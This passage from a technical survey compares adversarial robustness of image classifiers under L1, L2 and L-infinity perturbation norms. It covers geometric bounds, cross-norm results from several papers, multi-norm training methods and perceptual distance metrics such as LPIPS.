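The L2 distance is b/‖w‖₂, so it is at least √(ε₁ε_∞). For radii of 5 and 0.1, this is √0.5, or about 0.71. A boundary with exactly 50 nonzero weights, all equal, can have this distance (5/√50), so no better general guarantee is possible. In 784 dimensions, the L1 ball on its own guarantees only 5/28 ≈ 0.18, and the L-infinity ball on its own only 0.1.

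Geometrically, a half-space that misses both balls also misses their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull includes all the points on line segments between the two balls, so a larger L2 ball fits inside it. Croce and Hein calculate the exact radius for every p-norm with p > 1:

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε_∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula requires at least two inputs and ε_∞ < ε₁ < dε_∞, which means that neither ball contains the other. For L2, q is 2, and the result equals √(ε₁ε_∞) when ε₁/ε_∞ is a whole number and is slightly larger otherwise. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula.

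### Why the argument fails for a whole network

A network's decision boundary is generally not a hyperplane, so robustness in both balls rules out adversarial examples only in their union. The L2 norm of the closest point outside the union is

√(ε_∞² + (ε₁ − ε_∞)²/(d − 1)),

which is about 0.20 in the example. A network could, for instance, have a small pocket of another class around the perturbation that changes one pixel by 0.101 and the other 783 by 0.0063. This perturbation is just outside both balls, with an L1 norm of 5.03, but its L2 norm is only 0.203. The network could pass both tests and still fail far below 0.71.

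The argument does hold within a linear region, where every boundary is a hyperplane. Let ρ₁ and ρ_∞ be the L1 and L-infinity distances from the input to the nearest hyperplane that either bounds the region or separates two classes there. Croce and Hein prove that substituting these for ε₁ and ε_∞ gives a valid lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. In the two-input network at x = (0.4, 0.2), the nearest hyperplane is the region's side x₁ = x₂, so ρ₁ = 0.2 and ρ_∞ = 0.1. The resulting lower bound on the L2 distance is about 0.141, compared with a true minimum of 0.212.

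Like the test for a single norm, this guarantee is useful only if the regions are large. Croce and Hein therefore developed MMR-Universal, a version of the earlier training for larger regions that covers L1 and L-infinity together. They tested it with a mixed-integer solver, a relaxation and several attacks:

- On MNIST, with budgets of 1 for L1, 0.3 for L2 and 0.1 for L-infinity, they proved 79.2% of images safe in all three norms at once. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 87.6%.
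- On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, they proved 35.4% safe, and the upper limit was 36.2%. None of the other training methods gave more than 2%.

Robust training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images to 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for the same kind of network after normal training.

### Models attacked in another norm

Most published models are designed to be robust in one norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench*, a widely used ranking of robust models, covers L-infinity and L2 but not L1. The best robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 is 73.71% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 84.97% at an L2 budget of 0.5. These figures come from different networks, so they don't show how robust either network is in the other norm.

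Scionis and colleagues provide that comparison, because they attacked all 30 of their models in every norm. The table shows the robust accuracy of six of these models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the largest group of attacks. All the figures are upper bounds.

| Training norm | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
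| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L-infinity (top-ranked under L-infinity) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Number of changed pixels | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Robustness to L-infinity carried over well to L2 at these budgets, but hardly at all to L1. Of the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained for L-infinity, 11 kept between 58% and 71% accuracy under L2, but none kept more than 15.4% under L1. The four models trained for L2 kept 27% to 44% under L1 and 30% to 44% under L-infinity. Transfer to L2 also depends on the dataset and budget. The MNIST network that the region search attacked was also trained for L-infinity, but it had almost no L2 robustness at radius 2.0.

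The hyperplane formulas suggest why L1 is so different. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and an L-infinity distance of 8/255. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the L2 distance is 1.74 and the L1 distance is 96. If one input instead carries 1% of the total weight, ‖w‖₁, and the others share the rest equally, the L2 distance falls only to 1.53, but the L1 distance falls to 3.1, far below the budget of 12. L-infinity training favours a small total weight but doesn't directly limit the largest weight, which an L1 attacker exploits. This is only a partial explanation for networks, whose weights w change from region to region.

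The training norm doesn't determine how robust a model is under other norms either. All ten ImageNet models in the test were trained for L-infinity. Two of them had almost the same robust accuracy under that norm, 45.3% and 46.1% at a budget of 4/255, but they had 8.1% and 36.1% under L1 at a budget of 40, and 4.8% and 25.6% under L2 at a budget of 3. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

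Some of these comparisons depend on the chosen budget. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget varied. They therefore also rank models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. By this measure, the best CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity is 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

### Training for several norms at once

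The usual target of multi-norm training is union accuracy, the share of images that are still classified correctly under every allowed perturbation in all the chosen norms. It is at most the lowest accuracy in any single norm, and it can be lower because different images may fail in different norms. If 20% of images fail under L2 and 30% under L-infinity, between 30% and 50% fail under at least one of them. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) treats a larger union error as a sign of a stronger trade-off between norms, and proposes training methods that make union robustness for L2 and L-infinity easier to prove.

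*S2O* (2026) compares four training methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The first trains against L1 and L-infinity attacks, and the second against attacks in all three norms. The third, by Jiang and Singh, also encourages the network to give similar scores under attacks in different norms. The fourth is the third plus a new penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights. The table gives results for budgets of 12 for L1, 1.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity.

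| Method | No attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L-infinity attacks | 83.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% |
| Attacks in all three norms | 74.6% | 50.3% | 35.7% | 42.9% | 35.6% |
| Similar scores across norms | 74.4% | 51.1% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 37.1% |
| Similar scores and weight penalty | 74.9% | 52.6% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 37.5% |

The first method did worst under L2, the norm it left out. This is unsurprising because, by the convex-hull result, robustness at the L1 and L-infinity budgets guarantees an L2 radius of only about 0.61 even for a linear classifier, well short of 1.5. The new penalty raised union accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

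With smaller budgets of 0.5 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity, and the same L1 budget, union accuracy ranged from 55.4% to 59.9%. No perturbation within the L-infinity budget has an L2 norm above 0.43, so the L2 ball contains the whole L-infinity ball, and including L-infinity makes the test no harder. In all four cases, the union accuracy equalled the L1 accuracy.

Training for more norms doesn't necessarily produce a better model in each of them. In Scionis and colleagues' results, the ResNet-18 trained only for L2 outperformed the model trained for L1, L2 and L-infinity under all three norms. The two models come from different research groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training norms.

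Figures from different papers may also measure different things. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies. Under that definition, the first method in the table would score 33%, although at most 25.5% of images withstand both attacks.

### Human perception and real attackers

Critics often object that no p-norm describes what people notice or what attackers can do. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, argues that real attackers combine geometric changes, changes of meaning and image compression, and are not limited to one norm. Talluri cites MultiRobustBench, which measures 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. The models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, but this depends partly on the maximum attack strength, since a large enough change defeats any classifier.

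Natural disturbances give some support to the objection. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a normally trained network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. But fog is an unfavourable case for such networks. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, one L-infinity-trained network had an accuracy of 82.82% and an L2-trained network with the same architecture 88.23%, compared with 73.46% for a smaller, normally trained network.

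One alternative is to measure distance with a second neural network. LPIPS compares the values that two images produce in the hidden layers of a pretrained network, and it tends to match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. But the set of images within a given LPIPS distance is generally not convex, so the search is no longer a linear or quadratic program even within one linear region of the classifier. The distance also depends on which pretrained network the researcher chooses.

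The main argument for p-norms is that they allow exact comparisons. For a given network, image and norm, the minimum distance is a definite number that anyone can check, and for small ReLU networks a solver can prove its value. Perceptual attacks are harder to assess. Liang and colleagues ran four of them on the same ImageNet classifier with the same LPIPS budget and loss function, and the success rates were 38.5%, 56.8%, 97.0% and 100%. A researcher who used only the weakest attack would have concluded that the classifier was fairly robust.

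That classifier had been trained to withstand LPIPS attacks, and the budget was the usual one for its type. It still gained some robustness in the L2 and L-infinity norms. It classified 75.0% of unchanged images correctly. Under the strongest combination of attacks, it classified 40.9% correctly at an L2 budget of 4.7 and 45.2% at an L-infinity budget of 0.016.
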